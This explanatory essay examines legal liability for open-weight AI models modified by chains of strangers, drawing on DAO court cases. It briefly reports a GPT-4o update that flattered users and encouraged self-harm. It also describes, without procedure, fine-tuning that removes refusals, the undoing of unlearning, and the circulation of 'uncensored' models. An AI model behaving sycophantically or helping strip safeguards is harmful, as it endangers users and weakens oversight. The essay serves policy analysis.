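# Who is responsible when an open-weight AI model has been modified by many independent people

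## How open-weight models pass from hand to hand

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The company or laboratory that trained it publishes the weights as ordinary files. Other people then train the model further, blend it with other models or compress it. Many of them publish the result, which someone else may change again. The people in this release chain may not know each other and often live under different legal systems.

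A model at the end of a long chain of modifications has no single maker, and the person running it when it causes harm may have changed nothing. Lawyers have several possible grounds for assigning responsibility. The contributors could count as partners, or as members of an association. Responsibility could fall on whoever can change or stop the technology after release, whoever made a large modification, or whoever was careless. It could also fall on the company that first released the model, however careful it was. The closest decided cases concern groups that run financial software on blockchains. Which ground fits depends on how models change hands, beginning with what each person alters.

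### What a modifier does to a model

A language model turns one text into another through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Large models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights. The base developer, the party that first trains and releases the model, runs it over a huge quantity of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A much shorter round of training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The refusal behavior is stored in the same files as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can edit those files can change what the model refuses.

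Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs far less than the original training because it starts from a finished model. One person might fine-tune a model on medical questions and answers, and another on examples of complying with requests the model used to refuse. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new set of files.

A modifier can achieve much the same result with an adapter, a small add-on trained while the original weights stay frozen. In low-rank adaptation, a widely used design, the add-on to a large table of weights W is the product of two thin tables U and V, and the adapted model calculates with W + UV. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With thin tables 16 numbers wide, U and V together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Someone who publishes only an adapter is therefore releasing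 a small file that contains none of the base developer's weights and does nothing useful without them.

Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, with no further training. In its simplest form the modifier takes a weighted average at every position:

W(merge) = λ · W(1) + (1 − λ) · W(2)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the first model goes into the mix. It is a little surprising that this produces a working model at all. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the technique, gives the usual explanation: models fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to stay in one region of low error, so that points on the straight line between them also have low error. Averaging two models that different companies trained from scratch usually gives nonsense. A merge therefore tends to have one base developer behind all its parents,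 and several modifiers in between.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer. The person who quantizes a model usually doesn't intend to change its behaviour, but makes it possible for more people to run it.

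Hosting covers both repositories, which store a model's files for download, and deployers, which run the model on their own or rented machines and return answers to users. The largest public repository is Hugging Face, which held 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). A repository can delete a model's page, but only a deployer can see what users ask or cut them off.

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted how often each method occurs. They collected the metadata of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and linked each model to any predecessor listed there.

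| Method | What the modifier changes | Models with a declared parent |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Adds a small trained module to frozen weights | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuning | Updates the weights with new data | 243,502 |
| Quantization | Lowers the precision of the weights | 124,908 |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | 14,455 |

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that serves a model from its own computers can replace it if problems appear. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model of its ChatGPT service, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than 3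 million downloads a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release.

Each download creates a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can take down its own page, publish a corrected version or declare the licence over, but the files on other people's disks stay as they were. A model does become much harder to obtain once its main source stops offering it, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, but other sources appear quickly.

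*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, along with 8,164 compressed copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. That is about 2.4 copies for each original, spread across separate accounts and file formats. One account had published 936 of the copies. Its page disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of its files are still circulating.

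The base developer also cannot lock the weights before release. It can ship filters that screen questions and answers, but a user who runs the model can leave them out. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge so that modifiers cannot easily restore it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid it. Keeping harmful material out of the original training text seems to hold up better. The base developer has to make that choice before release, while it still has some control over the outcome.

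### What is on record about real chains

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped these chains using the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and every available model card, the descriptive page that an uploader can attach to a model. They built family trees by linking each model to any model it was declared to be derived from.

The family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of these are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes have descendants. Other family trees are far larger, and some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

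A model's licence can change as the model is passed on. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child had a different licence in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000 cases. Most of the changes were from restrictive or commercial licences toward permissive ones or "copyleft" ones, which allow reuse on condition that later versions carry the same terms. Google, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative of its Gemma models to pass on the Gemma licence too, which includes a list of forbidden uses. Yet when a Gemma derivative is labelled with a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are permissive and have no such conditions. Some of these changes may well breach the original terms. Whether or not they do, a deployer several steps down may never see the conditions that the base developer set.

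Derivative models also tend to have less documentation. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30% of derivative models have cards with wording typical of automatic generation.

All this describes only the links that uploaders chose to declare, and most declare none. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found a named parent for fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face. A newer count by Wei and colleagues found a usable link for 750,495 models, or 29%. Some of the other 71% have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but nobody can tell from the metadata which ones. The field is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify what uploaders enter. Comparing models' weights can sometimes identify a missing parent. Researchers also disagree on how many models have a card. Horwitz and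 colleagues put the share without one above 60%, whereas Laufer and colleagues counted cards for 67% of models.

It is hard to count how many models descend from a base model, as Alibaba's Qwen family shows. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 that same month, according to Fortune (2026). At the reported rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, growth explains some of the difference between these figures, but not most of it.

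Long chains of modification matter more when many people use the models at the end of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of the downloads in its sample went to models that had been derived two or more times, a small but not negligible share. The study used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and covered the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all. Paid, trained annotators traced each model's origin by hand. The sample includes only the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Repeatedly derived models could well have a higher share of the other half, where small projects by private individuals are more common.

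People outside companies often make and repackage these models. Longpre and colleagues found that models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from about 70% to 37%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

Most people who modify open-weight models do not appear to work together. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that removed refusals from models and at least 1,011 that repackaged the results, and only 24% of the first group also did repackaging. The repackagers used publicly available models, and 10a Labs observed no explicit coordination with the accounts that had removed the refusals. The busiest repackager, though, describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public, and one commercial AI service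 commissioned a model from a well-known producer of such models, after which community accounts repackaged it 73 times. The counts are approximate because 10a Labs sorted the models with a single AI classifier and did not check the results by hand. Still, the general pattern is that strangers build on each other's uploads, and any theory that treats a chain of modifications as a joint enterprise has to account for that.

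### Which harms people have traced to modified models

The clearest case is sexual imagery of children. Bengio et al. and Casper et al. both identify modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for generating it.

For text models, there is more evidence about the supply of modified models than about the harm they cause. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identified 11,598 models without their usual refusals among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend such models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as malicious by design, for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for honest or dishonest ends.

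Most of this is deliberate misuse, where at least one person in the chain wants the harmful result and is the obvious one to blame. It is harder to assign blame for accidents.

### A chain of four

Suppose company A trains a language model, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and releases the weights. B, who is anonymous, fine-tunes the model to stop refusing and uploads the result. C, a hobbyist, merges B's version with a medical model and uploads the merged model. D, a business, downloads it and runs it in a paid health app. The app recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and a patient follows the advice and loses $1 million.

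The chain is invented, but each step is ordinary. C's merge is the least common step, since merges make up only about 2% of the derivatives Wei and colleagues counted. It is also the step that makes responsibility hardest to assign. For the merge to work well, the medical model very probably descends from A's weights too. In that case, both halves of the merge derive from A's work, and a fifth person, the maker of the medical model, has contributed to the outcome without dealing with B, C or D.

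The cause of the bad advice is also unclear. A's original model might have declined to name a dose, in which case B's change is why the app gave one. The averaging might have damaged what the medical model had learned about drugs. Or the medical model might have given the wrong dose from the start, and D could have caught the error by testing the app before selling it. More than one of these may be true, and the patient would have difficulty finding out.

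When the patient complains, A is easy to find and can probably pay, but it cannot alter copies that have already been downloaded. B may be impossible to find. C can delete an upload but is unlikely to have $1 million. D can shut down the app the same day and is the only one of the four that dealt with the patient.

### Compensation, regulatory duty and crime

Someone who asks who is responsible for the patient's injury may be asking about money, regulation, or punishment. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

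A patient who sues for compensation needs a legal ground, such as a broken contract, carelessness or a defective product, and must connect the defendant to the loss. In common-law countries, the patient normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

A regulatory duty differs in that a public authority enforces it with orders and fines, and a company can break it before anyone gets hurt. Typical examples are duties to document a model or to report serious incidents. Fines go to the government, and the patient receives none of the money.

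In criminal cases, prosecutors must meet a much higher standard of proof than claimants in civil cases, and for most serious offences they must also prove the accused's state of mind, such as intent or recklessness.

So D might owe the patient the full $1 million without having committed a crime. A might be fined for poor documentation that had nothing to do with the dose, and owe the patient nothing. B might be prosecuted for removing the refusals in order to help poisoners, but probably not for the removal alone, unless a statute makes that an offence. In many legal systems, a court may treat the breach of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness, which helps the patient's claim. But it takes further argument to move from a breach to liability for the patient's injury. A finding that A was a regulated "provider", for example, does not by itself entitle the patient to compensation.

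When more than one party owes compensation, another rule determines whom the patient can collect from. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which may then recover shares from the others. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. If one party has disappeared, as B has, the other liable parties must cover its share under joint and several liability, but the patient goes without it under several liability.

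### What blockchain software has in common with a release chain

Courts and enforcement agencies have faced a similar question about software on blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, so no single operator controls it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. A protocol is software, made up of smart contracts, that carries out transactions by fixed rules. It might swap one digital currency for another, or hold a deposit and pay interest on it. Some developers keep the power to alter their protocols, but other protocols can't be altered by anyone and keep running regardless of what their developers later want.

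A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that governs a protocol by having its token holders vote. Tokens are digital units that people can buy and sell. The holders might vote, for instance, to raise a fee or spend money from a common fund.

DAO cases are a useful test for release chains because both involve many independent contributors, often no company to sue, and code that stays in use after its author stops working on it. They differ most in how decisions are made, since token holders vote together on one protocol, while people who modify a model may not know of each other.

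## Are the contributors partners or members of an association?

The injured patient would be best off if the contributors were partners. Every member of a general partnership is liable for all of its debts, so the patient could collect the full $1 million from A even though B has disappeared and C cannot pay. A court can also find that people became partners without knowing it, even if they never signed or registered anything or called themselves partners.

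If the four are not partners, they might still be an unincorporated association, a looser kind of group that a claimant can sue under its own name. Federal courts in California have considered both classifications in three disputes over DAOs.

### When people become partners

Under California law, two or more persons who associate to "carry on as coowners a business for profit" form a general partnership, unless they set up a company or some other formal entity. They must have meant to do business together, but they need not have meant to form a partnership. Most other US states have similar rules because they also based their statutes on a model law, the Revised Uniform Partnership Act.

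Co-ownership is usually the most disputed point. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California listed facts that help prove a partnership: the supposed partners have a right to take part in management, share profits and losses, and contribute money, property or services. The right to take part in management is close to essential and matters more than profit sharing. Courts presume that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner in it, but people can be partners without agreeing to share profits, because California's legislature removed that requirement from the definition of a partnership.

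Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant may sue the partnership, any partner, or all of them together. A partner might not be personally liable for what the partnership did before they joined.

All this applies only to the partnership's own debts. A partnership would give the patient more people to collect from, but the patient would still have to show that someone acting for the partnership was careless or broke some other legal duty.

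### bZx: token holders as partners

The bZx protocol let people lend digital currency and trade with borrowed money. At first, a limited liability company called bZeroX ran it. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO governed through BZRX tokens, and the company dissolved. Kistner said on a public call that if regulators asked the project to comply, there would be nothing it could really do, because "we've given it all to the community".

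Less than three months later, a hacker emailed one of the developers a Word document containing malicious software. The developer opened it on a personal computer, which gave the hacker a private key, a kind of password, to the protocol's funds on two of the three blockchains it used. Users lost about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence, naming the founders, two of their companies and two investors as partners in the DAO.

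The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they plausibly support the claim. The judge found that the users had plausibly alleged carelessness, partly because the protocol's creators had told them never to worry about hacking, and hackers had already struck it three times in 2020.

The judge then considered whether the token holders were partners. The founders did not appear to dispute that the token holders were an association or that the protocol was a business for profit. To show co-ownership, the users alleged that token holders could propose and vote on changes, spend the treasury on hiring people, and distribute it among themselves. The founders answered that the votes covered only a narrow set of the protocol's settings. The judge held that this made no difference, because partners can each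 control just part of a business.

The founders also warned that unlimited personal liability for every token holder would radically expand partnership law. This objection is serious because someone holding a few dollars' worth of tokens could owe millions. But it did not persuade the judge, because the people behind the DAO could have registered it as an LLC and had chosen not to.

The users argued that anyone who held a BZRX token was a partner, however small the holding. Leveragebox LLC, one of the founders' companies, operated the trading platform when the hack happened, but the judge dismissed the claim against it because the users had not alleged that it held tokens, helped manage the DAO or shared its profits. The two investors stayed in the case, although both denied ever having held tokens. Holding tokens that carried a vote could therefore make a company a partner, even though running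 the software did not.

Bean left the case because the users had shown too little connection between Bean and California, although they had plausibly alleged that Bean was a partner. A court with power over a partnership does not automatically have power over every partner. That would be a recurring obstacle in a release chain, where the contributors often live in different countries.

### Ooki: an association that never came to court

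The DAO later changed its name to Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued it for running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check customers' identities. The CFTC described the DAO as an unincorporated association.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the state and federal tests for an unincorporated association. Under California law, it is a group of two or more persons who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. They must also act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires a court to recognise the group. The federal test is similar but does not require the purpose to be lawful.

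Before a lawsuit can proceed, the claimant must serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the papers. Ooki DAO had no address and no officers, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum, where somebody soon started a discussion of what to do about the lawsuit. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected. They argued that the DAO was a technology, that suing it was like suing the internet, and that the CFTC should find and serve individual members. The CFTC answered, as the National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update* reported, that the law did not require it to serve every member of an association.

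Judge William Orrick ordered the CFTC to also serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens, and then sided with the agency. The founders had once controlled the protocol with administrator keys, which could change its code, pause trading and move users' funds. Token holders now voted on how to use those keys, so the CFTC was suing people for what they did with a technology. Token holders who voted against a proposal, or didn't vote at all, still shared the purpose of governing the DAO, and anyone who did not want that power could have sold their tokens. The judge reasoned that the protocol was operating unregistered and that "someone must be responsible".

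Nobody appeared for the DAO, so in June 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also barred further violations and granted the CFTC's request to remove the website. According to the *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023), the order extends to companies that provide the DAO with web hosting or register its domain name.

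The judgment is weaker authority than its outcome suggests. The judge took the CFTC's allegations as true because the DAO did not contest them, although outside groups did argue about the law. Legal experts whom Blockworks interviewed for *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* thought the judgment had limited value as precedent.

### The dispute over making voters pay

On the day it sued the DAO, the CFTC also announced a settlement with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner, with a $250,000 penalty. Part of the settlement concerned what the founders had done through their company. The rest was based on their membership of the DAO, because the CFTC defined the association as the token holders who voted their tokens to govern the protocol, and both founders had voted. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *Voter Beware*, pointed out that the CFTC could therefore pursue other voters later, although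 the order came from a negotiated settlement and no judge had ruled on it.

Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, agreed that the founders should answer for the violations but objected to this way of holding them responsible. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022) gives the example of two token holders, only one of whom votes on a proposal unrelated to the trading rules. Under the CFTC's definition, the voter faces personal liability for every violation by the DAO, and the other does not. Even someone who votes to make the DAO obey the law would take on that risk, so a sensible token holder would never vote.

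Mersinger also objected that the Commodity Exchange Act has no rule making members of an association liable just for belonging. The Act lets the CFTC hold one person responsible for another's violation if the first employed the second as an agent, controlled them, or knowingly helped. The CFTC had borrowed the membership rule from state law, citing two contract disputes and a case in which someone who slipped and broke a leg won $7,500. Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, which requires that they knew of the wrongdoing and intentionally helped.

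Mersinger's argument is strongest when the government wants to punish. A rule that members of a business must cover its debts makes more sense when an injured person is seeking compensation, because somebody has to bear the loss. The patient is seeking compensation, so the dissent would not defeat the claim. But it does show how arbitrary the line between members and non-members can be when membership depends on one click.

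### Lido: why three investors stayed in and one got out

Lido pools its customers' Ether, a digital currency, and puts it up as collateral to earn rewards for checking transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Customers receive 90% of the rewards, while Lido and the people who do the checking keep 5% each. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido, claiming that the tokens were securities it should have registered. Lido's three founders were abroad or impossible to find, so Samuels also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

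In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected an argument by a company named Dolphin CL that there was nobody to sue because Lido was only software that anyone could copy and run. Samuels was suing whoever operated one particular deployment of the software, which allegedly had a treasury and more than 70 employees. The same reasoning would apply against a deployer who says that a model is just a file. Anyone can download the weights, but D runs one copy of them for paying customers.

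The investors also argued that a partnership normally admits a new partner only if all the existing partners agree, whereas anyone could buy LDO. Judge Vince Chhabria answered that partners may agree on other rules, even without stating them, and that the founders had plausibly done so when they created a tradable token with voting rights.

Samuels claimed that token holders were partners only if they could take a meaningful part in running Lido. Each firm's position therefore depended on what Samuels had alleged about it.

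| Investor | Tokens bought | Alleged part in running Lido | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million, a tenth of the supply | Guided Lido's development and wrote code | Stayed in |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million worth | Said it would take part in governance, and gave a view on Lido's direction | Stayed in |
| Dragonfly | $25 million worth, then more | Voted to let itself buy more, and looked forward to a more active role | Stayed in, as a closer call |
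| Robot Ventures | An unknown part of a sale of 30 million | None | Dismissed |

Lido had publicly called Robot Ventures a strategic partner, and one of the firm's founders had praised the project. Samuels argued that Lido had brought Robot in for the same reasons as the other three, so it probably played a similar role. The judge accepted that this might be true, but Samuels had alleged only that Robot bought tokens, and buying tokens and praising the project were not enough to make it a partner. The judge said Samuels could ask to bring Robot back into the case if evidence of an active role turned up.

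Two of the firms argued that a partner must have ultimate control over the business, and that none of them had it. The judge held that only the partnership as a whole needs that control. Each partner must have agreed to take part in management with the others.

This order of 18 November 2024 came at the same early stage as the ruling on bZx. Judge Chhabria let Samuels start collecting evidence from the three firms, but did not find that Lido was a partnership or that the firms belonged to it. He left the partnership's exact membership to a later stage.

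The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in its commentary *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, nevertheless considers the ruling a serious threat to investors. It argues that a firm can now face unlimited liability because it allegedly intended to help manage a project, which is hard to disprove at the start of a case, and that defendants in class actions often settle once they have failed to get the case dismissed. The point about settlements is fair. But Davis Wright Tremaine also suggests that the judge practically turned California's DAOs into general partnerships, which is hard to reconcile with the dismissal of Robot Ventures.

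The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, can't see how to separate the LDO holders who are partners from those who are not, since every token carries a vote. The three disputes support his concern because each plaintiff used a different definition. The bZx users counted everyone who held a token, the CFTC counted those who voted, and Samuels counted those with enough tokens to matter. No court has chosen between these definitions after hearing evidence from both sides.

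### Suing a group and collecting from its members

A court may allow a claimant to sue a group, and later find that the group broke the law, without ordering any particular member to pay. Judge Orrick said explicitly that Ooki DAO's capacity to be sued did not settle whether it was liable. The default judgment was against the DAO, which had a treasury, and did not order any token holder to pay the penalty personally.

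Each partner in a general partnership is automatically liable for its debts, unless the claimant agrees otherwise or the law provides an exception. Liability is less predictable for members of an unincorporated association. Under the state cases that the CFTC relied on, members of a for-profit association are liable for its debts. In California at least, members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it.

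A right to sue "the chain" under a collective name would therefore be worth very little to the patient. The chain has no bank account, so the claim has value only if the patient can collect from A or D.

### Testing the four on each element

A, B, C and D do not look like the kind of association that partnership law requires. B, C and D each took a published model without asking its maker, and none of the four agreed to do anything with the others. A's licence might be a contract between A and each person who uses the weights, but permission to use the weights is not an agreement to run a business together. The holders of BZRX or LDO may also have been strangers, but each joined a voting group by acquiring a token.

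D charges for the health app and so is certainly in business for profit, and A presumably hopes to make money somehow. But they run separate businesses, each with its own customers and costs. B and C may not be in business at all.

Co-ownership is the element of partnership most clearly missing. D alone decides what the app does and keeps the subscription revenue. A cannot vote on the app's features or inspect its accounts, and A, B and C do not share any losses. A released the weights to the public at large, including D's competitors, so the release is weak evidence of a partnership with D, even though a valuable contribution can be evidence of one.

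The four would probably not count as an unincorporated association either. They share no purpose except perhaps the use of language models, which millions of other people share. They have no common name. C's merged model might include the name of A's original in its title, as derivative models often do, but the name only labels a file, and nobody in the chain acts on behalf of a group with that name.

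The closest precedent for treating modifiers as an association is *Niantic v. Global++* (2019), which Judge Orrick cited in the Ooki case. Niantic, a maker of mobile games, sued a group of hackers who created and distributed unauthorised versions of its apps for profit. The court accepted that they had a common purpose. But these defendants worked together under the name Global++, so they resemble a team of modifiers more than strangers who modify a model one after another.

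### Groups that come closer

Suppose C is a team of five who publish merged models under a shared name, vote in a group chat on which models to combine, and receive $3,000 a month in donations. This is fairly realistic, since the busiest repackager that 10a Labs found describes itself as a team. The five are plainly associated and manage the project together, but the profit element is harder to judge. If they divide the donations among themselves as income, a court could well find a partnership. If the donations only pay for rented computers, the team looks more like a club and probably counts as a nonprofit association.

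This bookkeeping can affect how much each member owes. Suppose that the merge damaged what the medical model knew about doses, and that the team was careless not to test it. If the team were a partnership, each of its five members would owe the patient the full $1 million, even one who had voted against the merge. If it were a nonprofit association, they would not owe the money merely because they were members, although whoever made the careless decision could still be liable for their own negligence. A, B and D would not become part of the group in either case, and the partnership would cover only the people who ran the team's project.

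Suppose A is a consortium of universities and companies that trained the model together. The members' steering committee votes on the training data and on whether to release the weights, so they share management much more fully than most token holders do. They also have a common name and an agreed purpose, so a claimant could probably sue the consortium as an unincorporated association. But if the members give the model away and earn nothing from it, they are not running a business for profit and so are not partners.

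That could change if the consortium began to sell access to its model and divide the proceeds. Being companies or universities wouldn't protect its members, because corporations can be partners. Paradigm argued otherwise in the Lido case and lost. Never voting might not protect a member either, if a court followed Judge Orrick's view that abstaining is a way of taking part. Which member has a provider's duties under the EU AI Act is a separate question.

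In the last case, the base developer, A, wants a share of the money, so its licence requires anyone who runs the model commercially to pay A 5% of revenue. Courts presume that people who share profits are partners, but under the uniform act a share of gross revenue does not by itself create a partnership. A payment that ignores costs looks like the price of a licence. If D takes in $100,000 a year and spends $95,000, A receives $5,000, whereas 5% of the profit would be $250. If D's costs rise to $120,000, A still receives $5,000 while D loses $20,000.

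A's position would be weaker if it took a percentage of D's profits and also had a say in how D ran the app, such as through a seat on a product committee or a veto over new features. A would then resemble Paradigm, which had both a financial stake in the business and a part in its decisions. A developer that only collects fees is closer to Robot Ventures, and its financial interest in D's success would probably not make it a partner.

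### Is the chain itself a common enterprise?

A lawyer for the patient could argue that this analysis is too narrow. The app exists only because A, B and C each did part of the work. A benefits when other people build on its model, since they make it better known and may improve it for free. People can be partners without intending a partnership, knowing every other partner or explicitly agreeing on profits. And if a court looks at each contributor separately, each can blame the others, and the patient may recover nothing. In the bZx case, the judge quoted an older ruling that courts will not tolerate partnerships that seek the advantages of business without its liabilities.

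This argument leaves out co-ownership, the one element that separates partners from people who happen to use the same materials. Two bakeries that buy flour from the same mill both depend on it, and the mill does better when they do, but all three are separate businesses. Someone who falls ill after eating one bakery's bread cannot collect from the other. Weights are a similar shared input, except that they are free and copying them doesn't use them up. Without shared profit or governance, the contributors have nothing to co-own.

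The DAO rulings fit this reply better than they fit the argument. In each case, the claimant could point to a treasury and to votes that decided how to use it. When Judge Orrick remarked that someone must be responsible, he was explaining why it was fair to recognise a group that already governed the protocol, not creating a group because there was a loss to cover. Judge Chhabria accepted that Lido gained indirectly whenever people bought its LDO tokens, but only to decide whether Lido had solicited buyers. He dismissed Robot Ventures from the case, although it also stood to gain if LDO rose in value.

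A rule that made every contributor a partner would also reach too far. If everyone who has modified one of Alibaba's Qwen models were partners, a student who had published one small adapter could owe damages for harm caused by a stranger's health app. It is reasonable to want somebody to pay the patient, but partnership is a poor way to achieve that. Fault, control, product liability and strict liability at least connect each defendant to something that defendant did.

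### Joint ventures and joint enterprises

A joint venture is roughly a partnership for a single project. It is harder to prove in one respect, because California requires profit sharing for a joint venture but treats it only as evidence of a partnership. If C and D agreed to build the health app together and split the subscription revenue, they would probably be joint venturers or partners, and how much of the work C did would no longer matter much to the patient's claim. C's upload and D's later download are not such an agreement.

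Joint enterprise is a doctrine of accident law that American courts developed largely in cases about shared car journeys. It treats the carelessness of one participant as the carelessness of all. In many states a claimant must prove an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose and an equal right to control how the group pursues it. D's app fails that test for the same reasons as before, including that only D has any right to control it.

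### What incorporation changes

A group can avoid most of this risk by setting up a company or an LLC in time to run the project. The company then owes the debts, and its owners can normally lose only what they put in. Goldman and Davis Wright Tremaine both see this as the obvious remedy for DAOs. Some states have statutes for this purpose. *DAO or Dare*, on JD Supra, names Wyoming's law on "DAO LLCs" and Utah's DAO Act. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that venture capital firms might invest only in DAOs registered as LLCs under such laws.

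The company has to run the business itself. Lido's founders had set up legal entities, but according to Samuels these only operated a website, and their own legal documents denied any control over the DAO. The judge held that these entities did not prevent a partnership. Kistner and Bean had also owned LLCs, but these did not protect them from the partnership claim, because the bZx users had sued them as members of the DAO, which had no legal entity of its own.

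For the merge team of five, an LLC would be a sensible precaution. If the team's carelessness injured the patient, the LLC would owe the $1 million and the other members could keep their savings, although the person who made the mistake might still be personally liable. A registered company also has a name and an address where the patient could serve legal papers. But the LLC may have only last month's donations in its account, in which case the patient might not be able to collect the full amount from it.

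No such statute would help the chain as a whole, because people need an organisation before they can register it as a DAO, and A, B, C and D have never had one.

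## Does responsibility follow control after release?

Since A, B, C and D do not form a group, the patient needs a separate reason to hold each of them responsible. One possible reason is that that person could still have prevented the injury after the model became public. Retained control is the power to change, restrict or stop a technology after releasing it. Courts and regulators have dealt with it most directly in cases about blockchain protocols, whose makers often keep some powers and give up others.

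### What a releaser can keep

The maker of a protocol may keep an upgrade key, which lets its holder replace or pause the code. The maker may also run the website people use to reach the protocol, and can turn visitors away there even if the code accepts anyone. Some protocols use relayers, who submit users' transactions for a fee, and whoever maintains the list of relayers can set conditions for joining it.

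Lawyers often mention fees alongside these powers. Fees are mainly evidence that the maker had a reason to keep the protocol running, and receiving them does not let anyone change or stop it.

The developer of a model can keep roughly similar powers, each with an obvious gap.

| Power over a protocol | Closest power over a model | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code with an upgrade key | Replacing a model on the developer's own servers | People who run their own copies |
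| Blocking visitors to the website | Closing a customer's account for hosted access | People who use the model through another company |
| Approving relayers | Gated downloads, where each applicant needs approval | People who get a copy from an approved applicant |
| Publishing a new version | Publishing corrected weights | People who keep the old version |

A developer can also enforce its licence against someone who breaks the terms, if it can find them.

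### Van Loon: software that nobody can unplug

Three of the main cases concern Tornado Cash, a protocol that Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched in 2019. It is a mixer, a tool that hides where digital currency came from. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explained how it works in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). Payments on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone can trace a transfer between two accounts. A Tornado Cash user instead deposits, say, 100 Ether into a pool, a smart contract that takes many people's deposits of the same size, and receives a kind of password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 Ether to a different account. An observer could easily match the withdrawal to the deposit if the pool had only one user, but this becomes very hard when it has thousands.

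At first the founders could update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools. A DAO took over decisions about some other parts of the project.

The relayers are optional. A withdrawal costs a network fee, and a user who sends Ether to the new account to pay it might create the link they wanted to avoid. A relayer pays the fee, then deducts it and its own charge from the withdrawal. If a user withdraws 100 Ether, the fee is 1 and the relayer charges 2, the user receives 97. The list of relayers was in a smart contract that people could still change. That contract also passed part of the relayers' income to token holders who had locked up their tokens to vote.

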